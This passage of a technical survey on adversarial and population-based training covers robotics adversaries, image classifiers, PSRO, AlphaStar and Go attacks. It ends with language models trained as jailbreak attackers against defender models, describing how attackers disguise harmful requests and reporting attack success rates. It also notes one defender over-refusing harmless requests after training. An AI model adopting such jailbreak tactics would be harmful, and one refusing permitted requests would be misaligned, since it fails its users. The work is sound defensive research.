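Vinitsky and colleagues leave open why populations help. A population may approximate the mixed strategy that a single adversary can't represent, as in the wind example. If so, other ways of approximating a mixed strategy should help too. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* reports results for MixedNE-LD, which adds noise to gradient steps to search for a mixed equilibrium. After training, a new adversary attacked each frozen robot. MixedNE-LD did worse than ordinary training against one adversary on all four tasks, but the gap was larger than the spread between runs only on the pole-balancing task (238 versus 498). This counts only weakly against the explanation, because MixedNE-LD may have failed to find a good mixture and the comparison didn't include a population.

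Another possibility is that training more adversaries, each from a different random start, makes it more likely that at least one becomes strong. If each has a 30% chance, the probability is 66% with three adversaries and 83% with five. But in the swap test, lone adversaries from other runs were already very damaging to robots that hadn't trained against them, which suggests that single-adversary training lacks variety more than strength.

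Domain randomisation, which uses no adversary, matched or beat the populations on the Hopper and the Ant. This suggests that varied disturbances may sometimes be enough, even without adversaries that adapt, but the method's failure on the Half-Cheetah shows that the kind of variety matters. Some later work deliberately encourages variety among attackers. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which still uses RAP as a baseline, describes a method called ROMANCE that rewards attackers for differing from one another as well as for doing damage.

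An experiment could separate the three explanations by changing one feature of RAP at a time:

| Training condition | If it matches RAP, the likely cause is |
|---|---|
| One adversary that receives a random number at the start of each episode and keeps it throughout | A mixed strategy |
| Several adversaries, with the robot always facing whichever is currently strongest | A better chance of one strong adversary |
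| Several different adversaries that stop learning early | Variety alone |

Vinitsky and colleagues propose giving a single adversary a source of randomness. For a fair comparison, each condition would need two versions, one with the same total training as RAP and one with the same training per adversary. Researchers should then freeze every robot, train many new adversaries against it from scratch, and report both the worst and the average result. Changes in friction and mass would need a separate test, because a mixed strategy might explain the robots' resistance to new adversaries without explaining their gains under those changes.

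*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) supports giving more weight to the worst cases. It combines a learned adversary with an ensemble, and gives more weight to the members on which the robot performs worst. On the Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Ant, removing either part made the robot less robust, and removing both caused the steepest decline outside the training range. These experiments don't vary the number of adversaries, so they can't establish why RAP works.

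### Classifiers that train on other models' attacks

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) developed a version of training against a fixed group for image classifiers. They designed it to fix a failure of single-step adversarial training, in which the attack takes one gradient step instead of many. Single-step training cut the Inception v3 classifier's error rate under such attacks from 69.6% to 26.6%, but adding a small random step before the gradient step raised the error to 64.8%. Training had made the network's gradient misleading, so the attacks it trained on had become weak.

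Tramèr and colleagues therefore took some of the perturbations from other networks, which they had trained beforehand and kept fixed. Perturbations that fool one network often fool another, and the learner can't weaken an attack computed on a network it doesn't control. They then tested the classifier with attacks computed on networks that had played no part in its training. These are error rates on ImageNet photographs:

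| Source of training attacks | Unaltered images | One-step attack on the classifier itself | Worst attack from an unseen network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| The classifier itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| The classifier and two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| The classifier and three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

The first two fixed networks clearly lowered the classifier's error on attacks from unseen networks. The third lowered it by only 0.6 points and made the classifier much more vulnerable to one-step attacks on itself, perhaps because it had trained on fewer such attacks. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from generating attacks separately from the classifier being trained, and that using a variety of networks adds little.

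They also prove that a classifier that resists its fixed training attackers will have limited error against a future attacker who can't see its weights, as long as this attacker is not "much stronger" on average. But when attackers could see the weights and used several gradient steps or a random first step, classifiers trained with an ensemble were about as vulnerable as those trained on one-step attacks against themselves.

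Which defence looks best can depend on whether accuracy is averaged over attacks or measured in the worst case, as a 2017 competition showed. One of Tramèr and colleagues' classifiers came first among 70 entries in the opening round, which scored entries by their average accuracy against all the submitted attacks. The eventual winner, a different defence, averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The entry with the best worst-case accuracy randomly altered images before passing them to Tramèr and colleagues' classifier, and its accuracy never fell below 53.6%.

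More recent tests suggest that the choice of fixed networks matters more than it seemed in 2017. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 network designs with ordinary adversarial training and passed attacks between a selection of them. Adversarially trained targets kept 48.1% accuracy against attacks from standard networks but only 13.2% against attacks from other adversarially trained networks. Tramèr and colleagues had found that attacks computed on adversarially trained networks were weaker, not stronger, but their networks had learned to produce misleading gradients. A learner trained only on attacks from standard networks may therefore be vulnerable to the most dangerous attacks, which could well count as "much stronger" and fall outside the theorem.

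Adversarial training has held up better against attacks from a standard network. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared gradient-based attacks computed on one such network. Replacing a simple one-step attack with one of the strongest newer ones raised the success rate from 40.0% to 49.7% against an adversarially trained model, and from 54.6% to 84.6% against a standard model. *RobustBlack* (2024) likewise found that conclusions from tests on weak defences didn't hold for stronger ones.

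### Several kinds of perturbation

Adversaries can also differ in what they are allowed to do. One may change every pixel slightly, another may change a few pixels a lot, and a third may rotate or shift the image. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained classifiers against several kinds of attack at once. They distinguish the average error over the kinds of attack from the worst-case error, where the attacker picks the most damaging kind for each image. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on the first three of ten images, and another fools it on the next three. The average error is 30%, but the worst-case error is 60%. If both attacks succeeded on the same three images, both errors would be 30%.

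Sometimes no classifier can resist both of two kinds of attack. In Tramèr and Boneh's example, the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and each of $d$ weak features is mostly noise but averages $\eta$ times the label. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.02$, the weak features are informative together because they add up to about 200 in one class and −200 in the other. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.04 can reverse all the weak features but hardly affect the strong one, while an attacker who can make changes totalling 2 can reverse the strong feature but hardly affect the sum of the weak ones.

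A classifier can resist either attacker alone by relying on the features that attacker can't reverse, but it can't resist both. An input labelled +1 with its weak features reversed has the same distribution as an input labelled −1 with its strong feature reversed. Any answer the classifier gives is wrong for one of them, so its average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

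Real images are less extreme. Tramèr and Boneh compared training on all the attacks with training on only the most damaging one for each image, the same choice between mean and maximum that GMAN's generator faces. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Small changes everywhere or large changes to a few pixels: average | Worst case | Small changes everywhere or rotation and shifting: average | Worst case |
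|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes everywhere only | 44.9% | 16.4% | 40.0% | 8.7% |
| All attacks | 62.5% | 59.4% | 73.0% | 65.2% |
| Most damaging attack | 64.1% | 61.1% | 72.4% | 65.7% |
| Best possible if the attacks didn't conflict | 68.6% | 66.2% | 76.8% | 71.0% |

The last row shows an ideal case, which combines the accuracies of separate classifiers, each trained and tested on one kind of attack. Training on several kinds was far better than training on one, though accuracy was roughly 4 to 7 points below that ideal. The two ways of combining attacks gave similar results. With only 1,000 test images, gaps of one or two points could be due to chance.

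MNIST was harder, which is surprising for such simple images. A classifier trained against three limits on pixel changes kept only 52% accuracy under attack. It had learned to ignore any pixel change below a threshold, which blocks small changes spread across the whole image but not larger changes to fewer pixels. The gradient is zero below the threshold, so gradient-based attacks couldn't find these larger changes. Training therefore never exposed the weakness, but attacks that don't use gradients did.

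Attackers can also combine methods. Tramèr and Boneh mixed a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes, so that together they used the budget of a single attack. This cut the accuracy of the classifier trained on whichever attack was most damaging from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Both classifiers had trained on each kind of attack, but never on a combination. RAP's robots also meet their adversaries one at a time, so they too may be vulnerable to opponents who coordinate.

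The conflict between attacks persists in recent work, and it isn't symmetrical. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measures how brief training on each of 21 kinds of attack affects resistance to the others. Training on limited pixel changes improved resistance to most "semantic" changes, which include natural image corruptions, but training on most semantic changes tended to reduce resistance to limited pixel changes. A developer who adds kinds of attack indiscriminately could therefore make a classifier worse at resisting the ones it already handled.

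Better training can still improve the worst case. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of a network's weights, and reports the best "union" accuracy so far on CIFAR-10, which is the share of images classified correctly under each of three kinds of pixel change. Union accuracy can never exceed the accuracy against the most damaging single kind. *Generalist++* (2025) instead defines union robustness as the average of two accuracies, so a classifier that scores 60% against one attack and 20% against another would get 40%, although it classifies at most 20% of the images correctly under both.

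## Adding new opponents as training goes on

Developers can start with one opponent and add another each time training finds a strategy that beats the current learner, so they don't have to guess in advance how many opponents they need. In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, this eventually reaches an equilibrium if every new opponent is the best possible reply. Trained networks rarely meet that condition, and new attackers have repeatedly beaten networks that had learned to resist every earlier one.

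### Why self-play goes in circles

In self-play, a learner trains against its own latest version. Suppose it is learning rock-paper-scissors and always switches to the move that beats that version. Starting from rock, it moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before, so a developer who checks only that result would think the learner was steadily improving, even though the fourth version is identical to the first.

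Fictitious play changes this by having the learner respond to all its past versions, weighted equally. After one round of rock and one of paper, the record is half rock and half paper. Against that mixture, paper earns ½ on average, scissors 0 and rock −½, so the learner stays with paper. It switches to scissors only once paper makes up more than two-thirds of the record. The learner still rotates through the moves, in longer and longer runs, but the record approaches one-third of each move, which is the equilibrium.

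### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a general procedure called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. A policy here is a complete trained network, and an oracle is whatever training method produces a new one. Each player starts with a single policy, and the procedure repeats four steps:

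1. Play every policy against every opposing policy, and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Treat the table as a small game and compute a mixture over each player's policies, such as a Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new policy for each player against the other player's mixture, drawing one opponent from it for each episode.
4. Add the new policies to the population. Stop if they do no better than the existing mixture.

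This is what happens in rock-paper-scissors if both players start with rock:

| | Population | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Gain from the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Round 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Afterwards | Rock, paper, scissors | One-third each | Any move | 0 |

PSRO adds the same moves as self-play, in the same order. Self-play would now return to rock, but PSRO has a table with all three moves and finds the mixture that no move can beat. The last column shows the mixture's exploitability, which stays at 1 until the final move is added. A population can therefore need only one more strategy to reach an equilibrium and still be as exploitable as it was at the start. Lanctot and colleagues note that PSRO must add every strategy in the game in the worst case, as it does here, but they cite evidence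 that many games need far fewer.

The mixture used in step 2 determines the method. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives a form of self-play, and equal weights give fictitious play. Using a Nash equilibrium as the mixture gives double oracle, an older algorithm that is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Oliehoek and colleagues used a related method to build mixtures of GAN networks. Lanctot and colleagues preferred a compromise that gives every policy at least a small probability, because a policy trained only against an equilibrium mixture may do badly against opponents that the mixture leaves out.

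The guarantee assumes exact best responses. With neural networks, step 3 is a reinforcement-learning run that may miss a successful attack, and PSRO then stops with the weakness still there. The table also grows exponentially with the number of players. With $K$ policies for each of $n$ players, it has $K^n$ entries, so 20 policies each require 400 entries for two players and 3.2 million for five. Lanctot and colleagues also describe a parallel version that estimates the mixtures during training without storing the table, with some loss of accuracy.

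Researchers are still trying to reduce the amount of play, as in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026). *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses large language models to generate policies that people can interpret.

### AlphaStar's league

The best-known system with a growing population is AlphaStar, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained to play a war game in real time. StarCraft has many strategies that beat one another in cycles. AlphaStar's population, the league, consists of frozen copies of the networks in training, and three kinds of network contribute to it:

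- Main agents are the ones the developers want to use. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against all past members of the league. The other 15% are against past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters.
- Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents. If they win less than 20% of the time, they play half their games against older versions, which are easier to beat.
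- League exploiters play against all past members and look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

A frozen copy of an exploiter joins the league when the exploiter beats its targets in more than 70% of games or reaches its time limit. A main exploiter then restarts from a network trained to imitate human players, and a league exploiter does so in a quarter of cases. Exploiters don't have to play well against everyone. DeepMind (2019) compared them to practice partners who focus on exposing a friend's flaws.

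Main agents meet difficult opponents more often. When learner $A$ plays past members of the league, the probability that it meets opponent $B$ is proportional to

$$\big(1 - \Pr[A \text{ beats } B]\big)^p$$

where $p$ controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. Suppose $p = 2$ and the learner beats three opponents 100%, 80% and 40% of the time. The weights are 0, 0.04 and 0.36, so it never plays the first, plays the second in 10% of these games and plays the third in 90%. RAP, by contrast, draws its adversaries equally often. Vinyals and colleagues describe their weighting as a smooth approximation to training for the worst case.

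The full league trained 12 networks for 44 days and collected almost 900 frozen players. In anonymous online matches, the final main agents ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players. To measure what each part contributed, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments on one map with one pairing of armies:

| League | Main agents' Elo rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
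| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

Under the usual Elo formula, the 284-point difference between the first and last rows means the higher-rated agents would win about 84% of games. Relative population performance compares whole leagues when each uses its best mixture of members, and Vinyals and colleagues treat it as a measure of exploitability. But exploiters count as members of their league, so part of the increase in this measure may come from them and not from the main agents, which makes the Elo ratings better evidence about the main agents.

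Another experiment varied the opponents that main agents trained against:

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest, half hard past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play produced a strong player that lost more often than it won against at least one earlier version of itself. Training only against earlier versions prevented this, but the player learned slowly. Combining the two methods did at least as well as either one alone on both measures.

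The online matches show how strong AlphaStar was against people who didn't know they were playing it. Vinyals and colleagues say these matches don't directly measure whether someone could learn to exploit it by playing it repeatedly. The main exploiters became less successful as training went on, which suggests growing robustness, but these exploiters had limited time and kept restarting.

### Choosing a mixture for many players

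With more than two players, or payoffs that aren't zero-sum, a Nash mixture is a poor choice for step 2 of PSRO because it is hard to compute and there may be several. The new policies then train against whichever one the solver returns, and Lanctot and colleagues warn that these policies may overfit to it.

*A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) replaced the Nash mixture with alpha-Rank. Alpha-Rank uses a graph with one point for every combination of the players' policies. An arrow leads from one point to another if a single player can make that change and earn more by it. A random walk follows the arrows, with a small chance of going backwards, and alpha-Rank weights each point by the share of time the walk spends there. Almost all the weight falls on groups of points that arrows lead into but not out of. In rock-paper-scissors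 with one shared population, rock leads to paper, paper to scissors and scissors to rock, so each gets a third of the weight. The weights are unique, and a computer can find them by solving a linear system, even with many players.

Ordinary best responses can miss the policies that alpha-Rank favours. In an example from Muller and colleagues, strategies A, B, C and D beat one another by large margins, and strategy X beats all four by a tiny margin. Starting from C, PSRO with alpha-Rank adds D, A and B in turn. The best response is then C again, because it beats B by so much, and training stops without finding X. They therefore changed step 3 so that a new policy maximises the weighted share of opponents it beats, whatever the margin. X then scores 1, and the next best strategy scores ½. PSRO with a Nash mixture would have found X using ordinary best responses, because this example is a two-player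 zero-sum game.

With the new training step, Muller and colleagues prove that in symmetric two-player games the population reaches at least part of the group where the walk ends up. The method can fail when several players have separate populations. If every training step must return a policy that isn't already in the population, the population eventually contains at least one such group in full. In three-player Leduc poker, a simplified card game, the amount players could gain by deviating alone fell faster when PSRO used alpha-Rank with ordinary best responses than when it used equal weights or an approximate Nash solver.

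These guarantees describe where players end up if they change one at a time, but that outcome may not be safe. In the game with two attackers and a guard, every path of arrows ends with all three at A or all three at B, the equilibria that leave the guard most exposed.

*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) used correlated equilibria instead. These are stricter than coarse correlated equilibria, because even after a trusted device recommends an action to a player, that player can't gain by switching to another. In one example, two drivers at a crossroads can each go or wait. At the mixed Nash equilibrium, each goes with probability 1/11, so both wait 100 times in 121 and crash once. A device that tosses a coin to decide who goes prevents both outcomes.

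Games often have many correlated equilibria, so Marris and colleagues choose the one that spreads probability most evenly. If $\sigma(a)$ is the probability of joint action $a$, they solve

$$\text{minimise } \sum_a \sigma(a)^2 \quad \text{subject to } \sigma \text{ being a correlated equilibrium}$$

The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear, so this problem has a single solution that a computer can find in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. However, the table grows exponentially with the number of players.

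One version of policy-space response oracles (PSRO) trains a separate best response to each recommendation a player might receive, and it converges to a correlated equilibrium of the full game. If each player instead trains a single response that ignores the recommendation, it converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium. Both proofs assume exact best responses, and convergence can take exponential time, though it was much faster in practice. In three-player Kuhn poker, a simple card game, several versions reached a coarse correlated equilibrium to within numerical accuracy. But players can use such a solution only if they have a device that sends them recommendations, and the guarantee doesn't cover players who deviate together.

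A developer with one defender and several attackers can avoid both replacements by training the attackers as a single player, but step 3 then requires finding the attackers' best joint plan.

### Attackers trained against a frozen defender

The most direct test of robustness is to freeze the learner and train a new opponent to beat it. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) did this in two small games. Unlike the adversaries in RAP's swap tests, these new opponents trained specifically against the learner being tested. The opponents used to train the learner were all present from the start, as in RAP, but each received as much training as the learner, so a larger population didn't mean weaker opponents.

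In Laser Tag, two players on a grid score by hitting each other with light beams. Learners trained for 25 million steps. On average, new attackers overtook learners trained by self-play in fewer than 15 million steps, but needed almost twice as many to overtake learners trained with 80 opponents. Populations of 20, 40 and 60 also helped, and larger populations generally helped more, though the results were noisy. Training 80 opponents as well as the learner takes 81 times as many steps as training the learner alone. Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra training can be worthwhile if the defender has spare computing power or can limit how often an attacker plays.

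Attackers that trained for longer eventually beat the population-trained learners on average, but their average results against the self-play learners worsened after 20 million steps. Self-play therefore ended up looking like the more robust method. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an attacker against a self-play learner is less stable. If so, the attackers' failure is only weak evidence that self-play is a better defence.

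In the other game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the target, and a second player tries to keep the first away from it. The researchers found no successful attack until they let the players exchange symbols that had no effect on the game. Training with two opponents then made the player who doesn't know the target clearly more robust than self-play did. Training with 16 was no better than training with two, which Czempin and Gleave think is because the game has only a few broad strategies.

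Much stronger programs have proved easier to exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a "cyclic" attack on KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. In this attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones around a small enemy group and fails to detect that the ring is about to be captured. After KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, one version of the attacker won none of its 50 games. After further training against networks trained with this defense, the attacker won 47% of games, even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

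Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was KataGo's training on hand-picked positions. Another alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the design of the network was to blame. New attackers beat all three:

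| Defence | New attack | Defender's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Tricks the defender into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the same series of attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
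| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The first attack in the table took 6% as much computation as training the defender, and the separately trained attacker took less than 5%. The nine rounds made attacks harder, since the separately trained attacker almost always lost when the defender searched more deeply. But the last attacker in the original series, which used about a quarter of the defender's training computation, still won 42% of games when the defender searched very deeply.

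The final defender had failed to generalise. It still beat all eight earlier attackers in the series, so it hadn't forgotten them and wasn't simply cycling. The successive attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. People find these differences minor and can defend against all the attacks in much the same way, but the network apparently had to learn each variation separately.

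Go is a two-player zero-sum game in which both players see the whole board, so a strategy that no attacker can exploit certainly exists. These failures happened because training didn't find that strategy, not because of a limit in game theory. Tseng and colleagues suggest that methods such as PSRO might discover cyclic attacks and train the defender against them, but they didn't test this. They also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation. Training against a large enough collection of attacks might therefore work, but in their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

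### Whether variety or number matters

A learner gains no more from a hundred opponents that all play rock than from one. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) pictures a game's strategies as a spinning top to account for how much variety a population needs. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to almost everything, wide in the middle, and narrow again near the best play.

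In the simplest version, the strategies form layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. For example, rock, paper and scissors might form one layer, below a fourth move that beats all three. A learner that faces only its latest opponent can cycle through the lower layer forever. But if the population contains all three lower moves, a learner can beat every member only by moving up to the fourth. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that this kind of training makes progress if the population is at least as large as the lowest layer it occupies, or as large as the widest layer if the population starts below that layer.

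They also prove a version for games without such neat layers. The first cluster is the set of strategies in a Nash equilibrium, the second is the set in an equilibrium of the remaining strategies, and so on. If the population contains a whole cluster, any strategy that beats every member must belong to a better cluster. Adding opponents therefore helps only if they cover relevant strategies that the population lacks.

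A population can't realistically cover the wide middle of a complicated game. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In their construction, players use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following, then play out the result the cycle requires. A population can realistically cover only the narrower part near the top, so it helps to start there. This may be one reason human games were so valuable to AlphaStar. In the small-scale experiments of Vinyals and colleagues, the main agents' Elo rating was 1,540 with human data and only 149 without it, a much larger difference than the exploiters made. Human data also kept the agents practising a wide range of strategies.

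Czarnecki and colleagues tested the account on nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft, using about 1,000 sampled strategies for most of them. They repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with the weakest available strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, training reached the best strategy in almost every game. Some artificial games behaved differently. In the Disc game, no population was large enough to stop the cycling. In Blotto, where players divide forces among several battlefields, the clusters keep growing as play improves. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) looked for the same structure in human games and found many cycles among players rated 1300 to 1700.

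These experiments show how a learner can reach the best of a known set of strategies. An attacker can look outside that set, which matters a great deal in Go. Amateurs beat the original cyclic attacker, which beats KataGo, which beats amateurs. These results form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, even though the players differ greatly in strength. According to the spinning-top account, large differences in skill should prevent such a cycle, so KataGo must sit lower in the full space of strategies than its results against ordinary opponents suggest. A high average win rate therefore does not show that a learner has reached the narrow part of the top.

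The robustness tests also suggest, though less clearly than the theory, that variety among opponents matters more than their number. In the nine rounds of Go training, each attacker started from the previous one and all of them used cyclic attacks, so the defender met many opponents but only one broad type of attack. In Simple Push, two opponents were enough. In Laser Tag, where details of strategy can vary more, larger populations kept helping, even though their members differed only in their random starting weights. AlphaStar's exploiters had different targets from the main agents, and *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* found that giving exploiters specific goals made them much better at finding weaknesses.

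Adding exploiters to AlphaStar's league changed both the number and the variety of opponents, while Czempin and Gleave changed only the number. A cleaner comparison would keep the number of opponents and the training budget fixed and vary only how different the opponents are. Czempin and Gleave propose something similar. They ask whether a smaller population could give the same protection if its members were trained to be as different from one another as possible.

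## Language models trained as attackers and defenders

Developers train language models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, but people keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the training. The usual remedy is to collect successful prompts, train the model to resist them, and repeat when new ones appear. But a fixed collection can't adapt as the model improves, so the model may learn to resist those prompts and little else. Researchers therefore trained a second language model to write the attacks, at first against a frozen target. Since 2025, several groups have trained the attacker and the defender together. Most of these systems have one attacker and one defender, including several that their developers call "multi-agent".

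### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, first released in June 2025, in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender. Each round starts with a simple request, which may be harmful or harmless. As the attacker, the model rewrites the request, making a harmful one look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. A judge model then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused. The defender earns points for safe answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and the attacker gets the negative of that score. Without the harmless requests, the defender could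 win by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt, as judged by the reward model. The proof assumes that an unsafe answer scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and a refusal counts as safe. If the defender answered some prompt unsafely, the attacker could send that prompt every time and keep the defender's score at −1. The defender could then do better by refusing every prompt, so the two could not have been at an equilibrium.

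The guarantee doesn't cover harmful answers that the judge mistakes for safe ones, and it doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. The actual training rewards also include non-zero-sum terms for correct formatting and for keeping the original request's meaning. Liu and colleagues treat these terms as limits on what the players may do, so the guarantee covers only attackers that stay within those limits.

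Another gap arises because language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose the defender answers one prompt safely and helpfully 90% of the time, scoring 1, and harmfully 10% of the time, scoring −1, for an average of 0.8. If a different prompt holds the defender to 0.5, the attacker has no reason to use the first one, so the defender loses nothing by leaving the flaw in place. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a stricter equilibrium, called subgame-perfect, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every answer it might give is then safe by the judge's standard, because replacing an unsafe answer with a refusal would raise its score. This closes the gap in theory, but it requires the defender to be optimal on prompts that may never have appeared in training. MAGIC trains separate attacker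 and defender models in turn, so it is also a game with two roles.

Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more diverse, measured by similarity in meaning, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. That attacker used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of Self-RedTeam's. However, a version of Self-RedTeam without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks of all, so training against a changing defender is not enough on its own to keep attacks varied.

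To test safety, Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training only the defender on fixed attacks. Both methods included some ordinary conversation training, and they took about the same time. These are results for Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters:

| | Original model | Defender trained on fixed attacks | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak (disguised harmful requests) | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
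| Successful attacks, DAN (jailbreaks shared online) | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Self-play helped considerably on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the simple requests used in training, but made no difference on DAN. Against an automated attacker that plans over a whole conversation, it reduced the attack success rate only from 76% to 66%.

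### Separate models and a different payoff

AdvGame, released in December 2025, changes both main features of Self-RedTeam. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train the attacker and defender as separate models, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks on request is bound to be unsafe as a defender. They also reject the zero-sum game, in which the attacker wins when the defender scores badly. A defender that produces gibberish scores badly because it has neither helped with a harmless request nor responded well to a harmful one. The attacker can therefore win just by making the defender incoherent, which gives the defender little practice against realistic attacks.

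AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for making the defender treat one kind of request as the other:

| Request | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Offer safe, related information | Get the defender to comply |
| Harmless | Comply | Get the defender to deflect the request |

Gibberish now achieves neither player's goal. This makes the game general-sum, so it has no minimax guarantee. Paulus and colleagues show that an idealised version has a unique Nash equilibrium, because each player is penalised for moving away from its original model. The defender's answers at that equilibrium may still be unsafe.

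The judge also works differently. It compares two answers and picks the better one, which Paulus and colleagues consider more reliable than giving each answer a score. They tested the defenders on fixed attacks and on attack programs that adapted to each defender. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, HarmBench (known jailbreaks) | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
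| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| Successful adaptive attacks in readable text | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| Successful adaptive attacks with unreadable text | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |

AdvGame was much safer except against attacks in unreadable text, which its attacker never learned to write. Usefulness fell only slightly for this model but much more for Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 98.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests before training and only 69.9% after it. Some of Llama's resistance to attacks probably came from refusing too many requests.

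It is unclear how much of AdvGame's advantage comes from the new payoffs. One version kept the separate models and general-sum rewards but replaced the comparisons with scores, as in Self-RedTeam. Attacks on it succeeded 14.9% of the time on HarmBench, barely below Self-RedTeam's 16.8%, and 22.3% of the time on WildJailbreak. Other tests changed one part of the full system. Training the attacker helped, but less than having the judge compare answers or using a running average of recent models to generate training examples. The WildJailbreak rate rose from 8.5% to 16.6% when the attacker learned only to produce correctly formatted prompts, to 30.8% when the judge scored answers separately, and to 49.5% when the latest models generated the examples.

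### Attackers that repeat themselves

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training method. GRPO has a model attempt the same task several times, then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. Paulus and colleagues had found GRPO unstable in this setting. The Microsoft study got stable results by training the attacker alone before the defender joined, then switching between the two every ten steps. It also rescaled each of the judge's scores before adding them, so that no single score dominated.

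To see which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and trained each version three times. The table gives averages and standard deviations. XSTest contains harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Version | Successful attacks, HarmBench | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Harmless XSTest questions answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
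| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2% | 21.8 ± 5.4% | 95.6 ± 1.8% | 73.3% |
| Scores added without separate rescaling | 5.9 ± 5.0% | 30.4 ± 14.9% | 96.8 ± 2.1% | 73.3% |
| Switching every step | 6.0 ± 1.8% | 22.9 ± 6.6% | 96.3 ± 1.0% | 73.5% |
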